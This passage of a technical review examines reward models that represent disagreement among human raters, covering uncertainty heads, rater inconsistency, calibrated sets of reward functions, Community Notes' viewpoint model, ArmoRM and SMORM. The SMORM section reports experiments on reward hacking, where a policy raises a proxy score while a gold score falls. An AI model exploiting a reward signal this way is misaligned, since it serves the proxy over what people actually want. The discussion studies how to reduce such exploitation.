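At α = 0, the score is the share of the model's right answers that are confident minus the share of its wrong answers that are confident. At α = 1, it is CT − CF. The researchers use α = 0.2. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 pairs right, 420 of them confidently, and is confidently wrong on 60, its score is 0.42/0.76 − 0.06/0.44, or about 0.42.

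They also measure calibration, using the usual ECE for predictions and a second error for the bounds. A lower bound adds to this second error only when it is above the observed frequency, and an upper bound only when it is below. Bounds of 0% and 100% would therefore have no error. The ranking score penalizes such wide bounds, because a model that gives them is never confident and scores zero.

The study found that model size and initialization affected performance most. Most earlier work had started from general pretrained language models, and the study suggests that starting from models already tuned for reward modeling would have worked better. This is useful for anyone building an ensemble, and it also suggests that a comparison of two uncertainty methods on different backbones may mostly measure the difference between the backbones.

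However, the study does not test whether any method detects disagreement among people, and its ranking score could penalize a model that has learned the raters' preferences perfectly on a contested set. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A on every pair in a test set, and one vote is recorded per pair. A model that has learned this split exactly has no epistemic uncertainty, so its ranges shrink to points and it is confident every time. It is wrong 40% of the time, which gives it a ranking score of 0.11. If 95% of raters preferred A, a model that had learned the split equally well would score 0.78. The score therefore depends on how divided the raters are as well as on how well the model estimates its own uncertainty.

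### A head for the mean and a head for the dispersion

A reward model that measures its own uncertainty needs a second measure to recognize disagreement among people. *Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data*, in the programme of the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, proposes a "credal disjoint-head model" for this purpose. One head learns the population's average preference, and another learns a proxy for how widely preferences vary. The two heads learn along separate gradient paths. The abstract outlines this design and summarizes the results without numbers.

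A credal model gives a range of plausible probabilities instead of a single one. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) presents one for text classification, called CREDENCE. It runs five heads and takes their lowest and highest predictions as the ends of the range. If the heads give 0.45, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55, the range is narrow and the prediction that opinion is divided is fairly certain. If they give 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the wide range gives little indication of what people think. A separate output, trained on raters' recorded labels, predicts disagreement among them.

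Separating the gradients, the parameter changes that would lower each loss fastest, addresses a weakness of ordinary training. In a mean-and-variance model, one loss adjusts both outputs. Suppose the model predicts a mean difference of 2 and a combined spread of 1 for a pair, which implies that 98% of raters prefer A, but only 69% do. Training could correct the error by lowering the difference to 0.5 or raising the spread to 4. It will usually do some of each, so a mistake about the average preference is partly recorded as disagreement. Giving the dispersion head its own loss and parameters prevents errors in the mean from affecting it in this way.

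Another reason for separate outputs is that a prediction of 50% can mean either that raters are divided or that the model has not learned their view. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the true label distribution and epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence of the model's prediction from it. If the prediction is 50% and raters are evenly split, aleatoric uncertainty is 0.69 and epistemic uncertainty is 0. If raters are unanimous, the values are reversed. No formula that uses only the prediction can distinguish these cases. The paper cites a benchmark of nineteen methods that derive both uncertainties from the same predictions. The two estimates had rank correlations of at least 0.78.

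The proposed method freezes the backbone and trains two uncertainty heads, each on a different part of the backbone's internal state and with its own loss. The disagreement head learns to predict the entropy of the raters' labels. If three of five raters label a review's comments on the food "positive" and two choose "unknown", the target is 0.67. The ignorance head learns to predict the size of the model's error. A stop-gradient treats that error as a fixed number during the update, which prevents the model from changing its predictions just to make the error easier to predict.

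The choice of target can undo some of this separation. That method measures error as the distance between the model's prediction and a single correct label of 0 or 1. If 60% of raters choose 1 and the model correctly predicts 0.6, its error against the majority label is still 0.4. More data would not reduce this error, so the ignorance head learns some of the disagreement among raters. The researchers also caution that separate gradients do not guarantee meaningful outputs. For a reward model, the vote share would be a better target than the majority label if there are enough votes to estimate it.

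### What the disjoint-head results establish

The ICML paper reports two main tests. The first uses artificial data for which a formula gives the true uncertainties. The disjoint-head model ranked items substantially better than the baseline by epistemic uncertainty and no worse by aleatoric uncertainty. This test is the more informative of the two because it compares each output with a known answer. But artificial raters behave as their designer specifies, and the abstract does not describe any who answer carelessly.

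The second test uses pairs from HelpSteer3 on which raters disagreed. The baseline's two estimates were strongly correlated on these pairs, and the new model's were not. This is weaker evidence, because a head that outputs random numbers would also be uncorrelated with the other head. Zero correlation may not be the right goal either. The standard error of a share estimated from four votes is 0.25 when raters are evenly divided and 0.15 when 90% agree, so there is more doubt about the share when raters are divided.

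CREDENCE went further by comparing each estimate with something observable. On restaurant reviews, using a small backbone, its ignorance estimate had a rank correlation of 0.25 with prediction errors, and its disagreement estimate had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the share of raters who chose "unknown". The corresponding figures for an ordinary ensemble were 0.20 and 0.35. The second comparison favors CREDENCE, which learned from the raters' disagreement while the ensemble did not. On a dataset of emotions, CREDENCE's disagreement correlation was only 0.18. An "unknown" label may also mean only that the review does not mention the topic, which raters can all agree on, so a high share of these labels does not necessarily indicate disagreement.

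A stronger test on preference data would start with pairs that have many votes and hide most of the votes. As researchers restored them, the ignorance estimate should fall and the dispersion estimate should settle at the level found in the full set of votes. The ICML paper includes a similar preliminary simulation with held-out raters. It tests a rule that sends each item either to more annotators or to a category that preserves the disagreement, and the rule sent items in the predicted direction. The abstract does not give the size of the effect.

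For pairs that already have votes, a developer could get much of this from the counts alone, as with the ranges of 15% to 85% and 40% to 60% in the opening example. A disjoint-head model should therefore have to outperform a rule based on counts. Unlike that rule, it can learn from similar pairs, so it might recognize a pet-discipline question as divisive after two votes, or before any.

### When the raters' answers are unstable

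If a split persists as more votes arrive, both the counting rule and the disjoint heads treat it as a real division of opinion. But raters who are effectively choosing at random also keep splitting about 50 to 50, so the dispersion head would predict strong disagreement with little uncertainty about it.

Ghafouri and colleagues found answers of this kind in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses from 1 to 100. One person scored the same greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. If many raters scored greetings this inconsistently, a dispersion head trained on their scores would learn to rate greetings as controversial. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 57% of these 44 cases the content gave no basis for a stable preference, and that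 in 32% the person formed an opinion on the spot from whichever consideration came to mind.

Wording had similar effects in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same plan. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons between prompts the researchers considered equivalent, but the analysis covers only seven pairs of prompts.

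Their finding that filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of majority harm verdicts also comes from PluriHarms, but it uses a less direct measure of inconsistency. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation in random groups of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across themes, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

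That ratio can misjudge careful raters. A theme such as self-harm can include both a request for prevention advice and a request for methods. Someone who rates the first at 5 and the second at 95 has good reason to, but looks less consistent than someone who rates everything about self-harm at 90. The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the verdicts toward permissiveness. But if some of these raters are discerning or more tolerant, filtering them out removes a real opinion.

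The 18.6% figure is hard to reconstruct. In an appendix analysis, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Seventeen flips would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts, and all 28 would be 18.6% of about 150. If the percentage combines the two counts, removing the less consistent raters flipped only about 11% of verdicts. A useful control would remove the same number of raters at random, since close verdicts can flip whenever the panel changes.

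The study covers harm ratings rather than preference pairs, and it does not establish whether filtering improves a reward model. Still, it gives good reason not to treat the raw spread of votes as a measure of opposed preferences. If the unstable answers lean in one direction, the head that predicts the average preference will also be wrong. Developers cannot easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance, because demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency.

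Asking raters the same question twice separates firm camps from coin-tossers, and it could also give the dispersion head a better target. If a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, the product of each rater's two answers on an evenly split pair averages 1 for two firm camps, near 0 for coin-tossers, and 0.5 if half the raters are firm and half toss coins. Subtracting the square of the average vote gives the covariance between the first and second answers, which is zero for a unanimous pair. This covariance captures only disagreement that persists, including any caused by raters consistently misreading the instructions.

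Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that 15 to 20 repeats per rater are enough to identify unreliable raters. Training a dispersion head on repeated answers would probably take more, because the repeats would have to cover many kinds of pairs. The wording of any no-preference option matters too. Saravanan and colleagues show that if one button covers both "equally good" and "impossible to compare", researchers cannot tell from the votes how many raters meant each.

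## Sets of reward functions and the Community Notes model: representing who disagrees

Asking raters twice can show that a disagreement is stable, but a single measure of disagreement does not show which responses the same people favor. Suppose that 90% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 10% rank them in reverse. A then beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each with 90% of the vote.

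No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three vote shares. Fitting 90% for A over B and 90% for B over C requires a margin of 2.20 in each pair. The margin between A and C is then 4.39, which gives 98.8%. Training on the exact vote shares produces a compromise of about 84% for each neighboring pair and 96% for A over C.

A mean-and-variance model that draws each response's utility independently does no better if all the standard deviations are equal. When it fits the other two pairs, it predicts 99.5% for A over C. It can approach 90% on all three pairs only if two of the standard deviations shrink toward zero. With means of 1.30, 0.018 and 0 for A, B and C, and standard deviations of 1, 0.01 and 0.01, it predicts about 90% for each pair. But these values imply that raters disagree sharply about A and hardly at all about C, although the minority's ranking reverses the positions of both. The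 model fits just as well if C has the large standard deviation instead.

Two reward functions fit the votes exactly. One ranks the responses A, B, C and has a weight of 0.9, and the other ranks them in reverse and has a weight of 0.1.

### Pairwise calibration

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning such sets from the share of raters who prefer each response in a pair. Each reward function has a weight and counts as preferring the response it scores higher. A set is perfectly pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the weighted share of functions that prefer a response equals the share of raters who prefer it. The calibration error is the squared difference between these two shares, averaged over prompts and over pairs of responses from the language model. If functions with 80% of the total weight prefer a response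 that 90% of raters prefer, the squared difference for that pair is 0.01.

Unlike the ensembles that measure a model's ignorance, a calibrated set should keep disagreeing as much as people do, however much data it has.

The definition ignores how much higher each function scores one response than the other. Halpern and colleagues justify this by noting that, when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak, a language model trained on a reward function nearly always produces the response that the function scores higher. A developer could therefore train one language model per function and, for each request, pick one at random according to the weights. The responses would then roughly match the split among raters, which training hard on a single score can exaggerate. The developer could instead show users several models' answers side by side, merge them into one, or let each user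 choose a model.

Ignoring margins also has a drawback. A calibrated set, like the vote share, does not distinguish the two bus timetables from the two answers about disciplining a pet. The theory assumes that every rater has a definite preference on every pair, so it does not account for indifferent raters who choose at random. The individual functions' margins might be small for the timetables and large for the pet question, but the definition does not require this.

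### Learning without knowing who voted

A more direct approach would sort raters into groups, by demographics or past votes, and train a reward function for each. Halpern and colleagues object that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, that the same person's preferences change with context, and that small groups provide little data. Their method needs only the vote share for each pair, not rater identities.

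However, different populations can produce the same vote shares. In the opening example, the shares would also be 90% if 80% of raters ranked the responses A, B, C, 10% ranked them A, C, B, and 10% ranked them B, C, A. The raters who do not put A first would then want B, whereas in the original population they want C. A set that fits every pair perfectly could therefore give the minority the wrong favorite. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim for any calibrated set, not the true one.

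They prove that with one prompt, ten responses and exact vote shares for all 45 pairs, some set of at most 46 reward functions is perfectly calibrated. But no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in general unless P = NP, which would mean that a large class of problems computer scientists believe to be hard is easy.

An approximate set can be much smaller. The proof samples k raters at random, as in an opinion poll, and uses each one's preferences as a reward function. If the true vote share is p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five functions are enough for an average squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points, and eight are enough for 0.031, or about 18 points. These numbers do not depend on how many raters or prompts there are. However, the theorem shows only that a good set exists, and assumes that the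 reward model can represent each rater's preferences perfectly.

Another theorem shows that developers can remove reward functions that most raters would reject, identified by how often they disagree with a randomly chosen rater, without losing much calibration. But this can remove a function that represents a minority's view. In the opening example, the reversed function disagrees with raters 90% of the time and the other function 10%, so a moderately strict cutoff removes the reversed one. The remaining function predicts unanimity on every pair, which erases the minority's view completely, yet the average calibration error rises only from 0 to 0.01.

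### Training each model on the remaining error

Since finding the best set directly is impractical, Halpern and colleagues build it one reward model at a time. They train the first model on vote shares and each later model on the residuals, which are each pair's vote share minus the current set's prediction. After each addition, they readjust all the weights to minimize the squared error.

In the opening example, the first model learns the majority's ranking and, as the only member, predicts 100% for each pair, so the residual is always −0.1. Training then fits the logistic function of the next model's margin to this residual. Because a logistic function cannot be negative, training pushes the margin down and the model learns the reverse ranking. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then fit the votes exactly.

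This target depends on which response comes first in the data. Swapping A and B changes the residual from −0.1 to +0.1, and the new model then learns to give B a probability of 0.1. If the order is random, the two targets for A (−0.1 and 0.9) average to 0.4. In general, the average target is 0.5 plus the residual, so the new model learns to counteract the current set's errors. On a unanimous pair that the set already predicts correctly, the residual is 0 and the target is 0.5, so later models are not trained to prefer the response that every rater prefers. They may rank consensus items almost arbitrarily, although the final weighting discourages models that spoil the set's predictions on too many of them. A later reward model is therefore better understood as a correction to the earlier ones than as the viewpoint of a group of people.

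### Eight models against a single yes-or-no model

Halpern and colleagues trained sets of eight reward models, based on Llama-3-8B, on each of four datasets. They measured calibration error on prompts outside the training data and compared it with a lower bound for a single reward model that always picks the majority's response. That model's error on a pair is (1 − p)², where p is the majority's vote share. Sets of two to four models already had errors below the bound on all four datasets, and the improvement leveled off at around six models.

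The bound is a weak standard, however, because it assumes the single model can predict only 0% or 100%. On a pair with a 60% majority, such a model has an error of 0.16, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 60% and have no error.

Even a model that always answers 50% can beat the bound. Its error on a pair is (p − 0.5)², and subtracting (1 − p)² from this leaves p − 0.75. The model therefore beats the bound on any dataset where the average majority share is below 75%.

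| Dataset | Pairs | Average votes per pair | Average majority share | Error of always answering 50%, compared with the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | 0.12 lower |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 lower |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | 0.01 higher |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries of posts) | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | 0.09 higher |

Two reward functions with equal weights and opposite rankings always predict 50%. On MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a set of two could therefore beat the bound without learning anything about people's preferences. The result on Reddit TL;DR is more informative, because a set has to learn something about the votes to beat the bound there. The bound is also hard to beat in that it assumes a model that predicts the observed majority correctly on every new pair. The evaluation lacks a comparison with a single reward model trained on soft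 labels and scored on its predicted probabilities.

The MultiPref average of 63% is also doubtful, because four raters choosing between two responses at random would produce an average majority share of 69%. The researchers excluded ties, but they may have left them in the denominator.

The researchers also tested whether the models in a set differ from one another by having each model rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and measuring how well the rankings agreed. The models were clearly distinct, although those trained on Reddit TL;DR were more alike. But independent mistakes would also make rankings differ, so this does not show that the models represent different groups of people. The paper's examples suggest that the models differ mostly in style. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five models all chose cautious, neutral answers that varied in length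 and emphasis, so those five do not represent the opposed camps on that question.

### Score distributions with several peaks

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) keeps one reward model but lets it output a distribution of any shape. A frozen language model reads the prompt and response. A small network then turns random numbers into a score in ten steps, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form one cluster or several.

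The evidence for several peaks comes from datasets with repeated ratings. In HelpSteer2, 28.2% of responses have helpfulness ratings that form separated clusters, and 24.3% have both low and high ratings. But with only a few ratings per response, gaps often appear by chance. If opinions about a response had a single peak, with 7%, 24%, 38%, 24% and 7% of people choosing the five possible ratings, three random raters would leave an unused rating between their choices 34% of the time. The 28.2% figure therefore does not establish that opinions about those responses have more than one peak.

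The model predicts several peaks more often when people disagree more. For helpfulness, it does so for 37.6% of the responses whose human ratings differ by at most one point, 55.5% of those whose ratings differ by two or more, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. But several peaks are only a weak sign of disagreement. About 53% of the responses with several predicted peaks have ratings that differ by two or more points, compared with 43.5% of all responses. Using several peaks as a yes-or-no flag for this level of disagreement gives an AUROC of only 0.59.

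The model's predictions closely matched human ratings of helpfulness, but they did less well on correctness. For correctness, they were closer to people's ratings than a baseline that predicts the dataset's overall distribution for every response on only one of three distance measures. The baseline did slightly better on the other two.

The sampling method is another reason not to read the peaks as shares of raters. By default, it uses classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the influence of the text sevenfold at each step, so the sampled scores do not follow the distribution that the network learned in training. Sampling without this exaggeration should reproduce the learned distribution most faithfully, but it lowers the RewardBench 2 score from 65.6% to 57.6%.

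A distribution with several peaks also doesn't show which peaks come from the same people. In the unanimous comparison from earlier, half the raters value two versions of a divisive answer at 10 and 9, and the other half value them at 0 and −1. A model could learn both two-peaked distributions perfectly, but if it draws a score from each independently, the first version wins only 75% of the time, because its 0 is sometimes compared with the second version's 9. Two reward functions keep the 10 with the 9 and the 0 with the −1, so they correctly predict a unanimous vote. However, each function adds a training run, and showing several viewpoints means running several models.

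### Viewpoints in Community Notes

Where developers know which rater cast which vote, they can represent viewpoints directly. The largest system that does this comes from social media. Community Notes, originally called Birdwatch, lets users of X (formerly Twitter) write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and the system publishes those that appeal to people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original model, which predicts each rating as

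rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The constant μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The rater term, i_u, is higher for lenient raters. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale, which the model learns from the ratings alone. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept, i_n, is the approval that remains after the model has accounted for leniency and viewpoint. A note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 for publication.

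Training minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large parameter values, which is five times as heavy for the intercepts as for the viewpoint factors. The model therefore attributes a rating to the note's general appeal only where viewpoint cannot explain it.

The table shows three notes with ten ratings each. For simplicity, μ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and each rater's viewpoint is fixed at +1 or −1. The two right-hand columns give the values that minimize the penalized error.

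| Note | Share of helpful ratings | Note intercept | Viewpoint factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarizing: nine raters at +1 approve, one at −1 objects | 90% | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Only one side: ten raters at +1 approve | 100% | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Broadly approved: four out of five approve on each side | 80% | 0.59 | 0 |

Birdwatch's earlier rule, which required 84% helpful ratings, would pass the first two notes and fail the third. Using the intercept reverses this. The second note's intercept is low because it has no raters from the other side. Its ratings therefore can't separate general appeal from partisan appeal, and the unequal penalties lead the model to attribute most of the appeal to viewpoint.

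Wojcik and colleagues compared the two rules in a survey of Twitter users. Notes chosen by the new model made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post, compared with 22% for notes that passed the old rule. Republicans rated the new model's notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than the baselines, and Democrats about 3 points. The researchers used this survey to choose the new model from several algorithms, so its lead may be partly luck. In a later survey, its notes reduced agreement by about 26%, but that survey did not include the old rule. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) had ten evaluators judge 160 notes from before and after the change. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

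### Disagreement on a second axis

A single viewpoint axis can represent only one kind of disagreement. Wojcik and colleagues found that a second axis added little, but they had only about 124,000 ratings after filtering. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found that a second axis improved predictions on held-out ratings, while a third added little. They interpret the first axis as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream press.

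They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters along the first axis. X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. The one-axis model represents this second group as weakly polarized notes with low appeal, which omits the fact that raters at one end of the second axis find them helpful. The notes' intercepts are equally low when the second axis is added, so this does not show that X should have published them. But it does show that raters can disagree strongly about a note with a small viewpoint factor, which would matter to anyone using the factor to find contested items.

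### From notes to responses

The same decomposition could serve as a dual-signal reward model, with the intercept as one output and the viewpoint factor as the other. Community Notes estimates these values for notes that people have already rated. A reward model would have to predict them from the text of a new response. When a rater compares responses A and B, the constant and the rater's leniency cancel out, leaving a personal margin of

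(i_A − i_B) + f_u × (f_A − f_B)

For the two timetables, the differences in intercept and viewpoint factor are both near zero. For the two answers about the pet, the intercepts are similar but the viewpoint factors are far apart, so raters at +1 and −1 have large margins in opposite directions. Averaging the predicted choices over the raters' viewpoints gives a vote share, which a developer can check against actual votes. The model can also compare the two versions of the divisive answer. Both have a viewpoint factor of 5, so their intercepts of 5 and 4 give every rater a margin of 1 in favor of the first.

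The opening example shows how much the intercept's meaning depends on where zero falls on the viewpoint scale. If the 90% majority is at +1, the minority is at −1, and A, B and C have viewpoint factors of 1, 0 and −1, the model ranks the responses correctly for every rater with all three intercepts at zero. Training a language model on the intercept would then reward A and C equally, despite A's 90% support. If zero is instead the average viewpoint, which is 0.8 on this scale, the same predictions require intercepts of 0.8, 0 and −0.8, and the intercept follows the average rater. In Community Notes, the penalties determine where zero falls. In a reward model, this choice would determine whether training favors the majority's response or one that both camps accept, so a developer should make it explicitly.

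Unlike the pairwise calibrated sets, the method also needs a persistent identity for each rater and enough overlap between raters to compare their judgments. The original model used only notes with at least five ratings and raters with at least ten, which excluded more than half of the 15,368 notes. It then dropped raters whose judgments matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with some authors of poorly rated notes. These filters removed about half of the remaining raters and ratings. They protect the system against careless or malicious users, but a reward model trained on the filtered ratings could underestimate disagreement, because some of the excluded raters may hold a consistent minority view.

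Dataset builders have an advantage over X because they can have all their paid raters judge a shared set of responses. This would reveal the raters' viewpoints and provide the overlap that the model needs. Users of X mostly rate notes they come across while browsing, so the two sides of an issue may see different notes.

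## Attribute heads: ArmoRM, SMORM and scores for separate qualities

Designers of reward models with attribute heads choose in advance which qualities to score, whereas researchers have to study the ratings in Community Notes to interpret its viewpoint axis. The attribute scores describe only the response, so to predict whether people will disagree about it, a developer also needs to know how differently people value those qualities.

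### ArmoRM: nineteen scores and one total

Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM, a well-known model of this kind, partly because preference labels discard information (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024). A dataset that records only the winner of each pair doesn't distinguish responses rated 1 and 5 from responses rated 2 and 3, so ArmoRM learns from the ratings themselves.

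Its backbone comes from an existing Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers froze this backbone and added a linear layer with 19 outputs, which they fitted to ratings from eight datasets. A separate small network, the gate, reads the prompt and gives each head a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is

R = g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + g₁₉r₁₉

where r is a head's score for the response and g is its weight for the prompt. Safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily draw out a dangerous answer, and hardly at all when a user wants help with a math problem. To train the gate, the researchers kept the backbone and the heads fixed and used the Bradley-Terry loss on ten preference datasets, with the final score multiplied by a learned constant β.

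ArmoRM also corrects for length. Most of its heads give higher scores to longer responses, and a weighted sum with no negative weights would inherit this bias. ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each head's score, with the multiple chosen so that the result no longer correlates with verbosity on a reference dataset. Verbosity can then have a negative weight in the total.

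ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model that supplied its backbone. It improved most on difficult chat comparisons (from 65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3), but lost 2.5 points on ordinary chat. However, ArmoRM also learned from additional ratings and preferences, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from scoring the qualities separately. Measuring that would require a single-head model trained on comparable data.

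The study measured accuracy but not calibration, and ArmoRM's published scores can't be used as probabilities without further work. *reward-lens* (2026), a study of the internals of reward models, found that ArmoRM's scores for the two responses in a pair typically differed by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the quality tested. The logistic function turns these margins into probabilities of 50.5% and 52.5%. In training, Wang, Xiong and colleagues multiplied the margin by a factor β that started at 100, which would give 88% and more than 99.9% for the same margins. The released model's score leaves β out, so a developer who wants probabilities has to fit it again.

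### Equal totals from opposite profiles

Suppose a reward model scores explanations of Schrödinger's cat on two qualities, detail and simplicity, and the gate gives each a weight of 0.5.

| Response | Detail | Simplicity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed explanation | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Simple explanation | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Middling explanation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

All three get the same total, so the final score predicts an even split for every pair. The separate scores show that the detailed and simple explanations have opposite strengths, whereas two middling explanations would have the same strengths. The total omits this difference, and training and best-of-N selection normally use only the total.

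### Whether the heads match their labels

ArmoRM has 19 heads but scores fewer than 19 distinct qualities. Wang, Xiong and colleagues list the heads in *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, the page that accompanies the released model. Helpfulness, complexity and instruction following each appear twice, from different datasets, and at least two heads score overall quality.

The same page works through a response to a request for synonyms of "beautiful". The head with the largest weight is code complexity, at 0.20, although a list of synonyms contains no code. Verbosity follows at −0.11 and instruction following at 0.08. The gate learned only to predict which response people prefer, so it can give weight to any head whose score helps, whatever its label. This is a single example, and a large weight matters only if the head's scores for the two responses differ. A head can also track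 its label reasonably well even when its weight in the total is hard to interpret. Human raters gave this response 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the heads predicted 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3.

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, also provide evidence about what information the frozen backbone makes available to the heads. They trained small classifiers on the internal states of 16 reward models, including the one that supplied ArmoRM's backbone. Each classifier predicted whether a response belonged to the upper or lower class on one quality. For that backbone, accuracy was 83.2% on harmlessness, 69.8% on correctness, 68.8% on coherence and 66.0% on helpfulness. The helpfulness result is only about eight points better than always guessing the more common class, which would get about 58%.

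Its 90.8% on complexity probably doesn't reflect better performance. Five of the 16 models scored exactly 90.9% on that quality, which suggests that about nine in ten responses belonged to one class and that those models predicted it every time. ArmoRM's heads are linear functions of the same internal state, so they probably have similar limits, although its regression on more data may extract more than these quickly trained classifiers.

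*reward-lens* measured how far through a network's layers a preference forms. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a single-score model, the score difference between two responses reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers, whichever quality the pair tested. In ArmoRM, it reached that point earlier on average, and the depth varied much more from pair to pair. The paper attributes this to ArmoRM's gate and multiple heads. However, it compared only one model of each kind, so their training data could also explain the result. The depth at which a score forms also does not show what the score measures.

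A more direct check would use response pairs whose human ratings differ on one quality and match on the others. If the head for that quality picks the higher-rated response more often than the other heads do, its label is informative. On ordinary preference pairs, the preferred response tends to be better in several ways, so a head can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to its label.

### SMORM: training both kinds of head together

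Ratings of separate qualities are harder to collect than simple preferences, and models trained only on ratings often predict preferences poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues combine the two kinds of data in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025, published at ICLR 2026). (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied MultiPref.) Their model, SMORM, has a preference head and several attribute heads on one backbone. The loss adds the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs to the squared error on attribute ratings. The pairs and ratings can come from different datasets, and training adjusts the backbone as well as the heads. A developer can then use the preference score, the average attribute score or the average of the two.

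One loss concerns probabilities and the other concerns scores, so the researchers first connect them using the slope of the logistic function, which is at most one quarter. If the predicted margin is wrong by 0.4, the predicted probability is wrong by at most 0.1. More accurate scores therefore put a tighter limit on the error in preference probabilities. The researchers then argue that, with enough data, training the heads together gives smaller score errors than training either kind alone, because both datasets help to determine the shared backbone. They assume that a single backbone is ideal for both tasks. If the tasks need different internal states, sharing could make one of the heads worse.

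Another theorem links the heads' outputs. It guarantees that

average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε

for some constants c and ε. With c at 0.5 and ε at 1, a preference score of 4 would guarantee an average attribute score of at least 1. The researchers use this to explain why the preference head works well without the attribute scores. But they also assume that the backbone's internal state stays within fixed limits, which keeps both scores within limits too, so a large enough ε always makes the inequality true. The guarantee is useful only if ε is small. Even then, a response with a higher preference score gets a higher guaranteed minimum, not necessarily a higher attribute score.

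The practical aim was to reduce reward hacking. In the main tests, the researchers trained reward models on Skywork80K preferences and HelpSteer2 ratings, then used them on prompts from another collection, Unified-Feedback. For the attribute head, they kept only rated responses that also appeared in the preference data, so SMORM's training data had extra labels but no extra text. The language model had 2 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, provided the "gold" scores used to check whether responses really improved.

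With SMORM, the gold score kept rising both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-N selection with up to 405 responses. The gold score fell in reinforcement learning with ODIN, which has separate heads for quality and length, and in best-of-N selection with GRM, which also trains the backbone to generate text.

A baseline that averaged the scores of separately trained preference and attribute models resisted hacking in reinforcement learning. It did worse than an ordinary single-score model in best-of-N selection, because the weak attribute model lowered the quality of the average. SMORM's preference head alone did about as well as the average of both its heads. The benefit therefore seems to come from training the backbone on attribute ratings, and a developer can ignore the attribute scores after training.

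When the researchers repeated the tests with a 7-billion-parameter backbone, the single-score model and GRM no longer showed clear hacking, although SMORM still had higher gold scores. The gold judge is itself a single-score reward model trained on the same collection that supplied the prompts. Like UltraRM in the anchor experiments, it cannot show whether people would disagree about the higher-scoring responses.

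On RewardBench, joint training raised the preference head's accuracy from 64.2% to 71.0% with 40,000 preference pairs, and from 68.2% to 72.8% with 400,000. In one comparison, the accuracy of the average attribute score rose from 66.0% to 79.9%. These gains reflect additional data as well as the joint design, because SMORM learned from both datasets and each baseline from only one.

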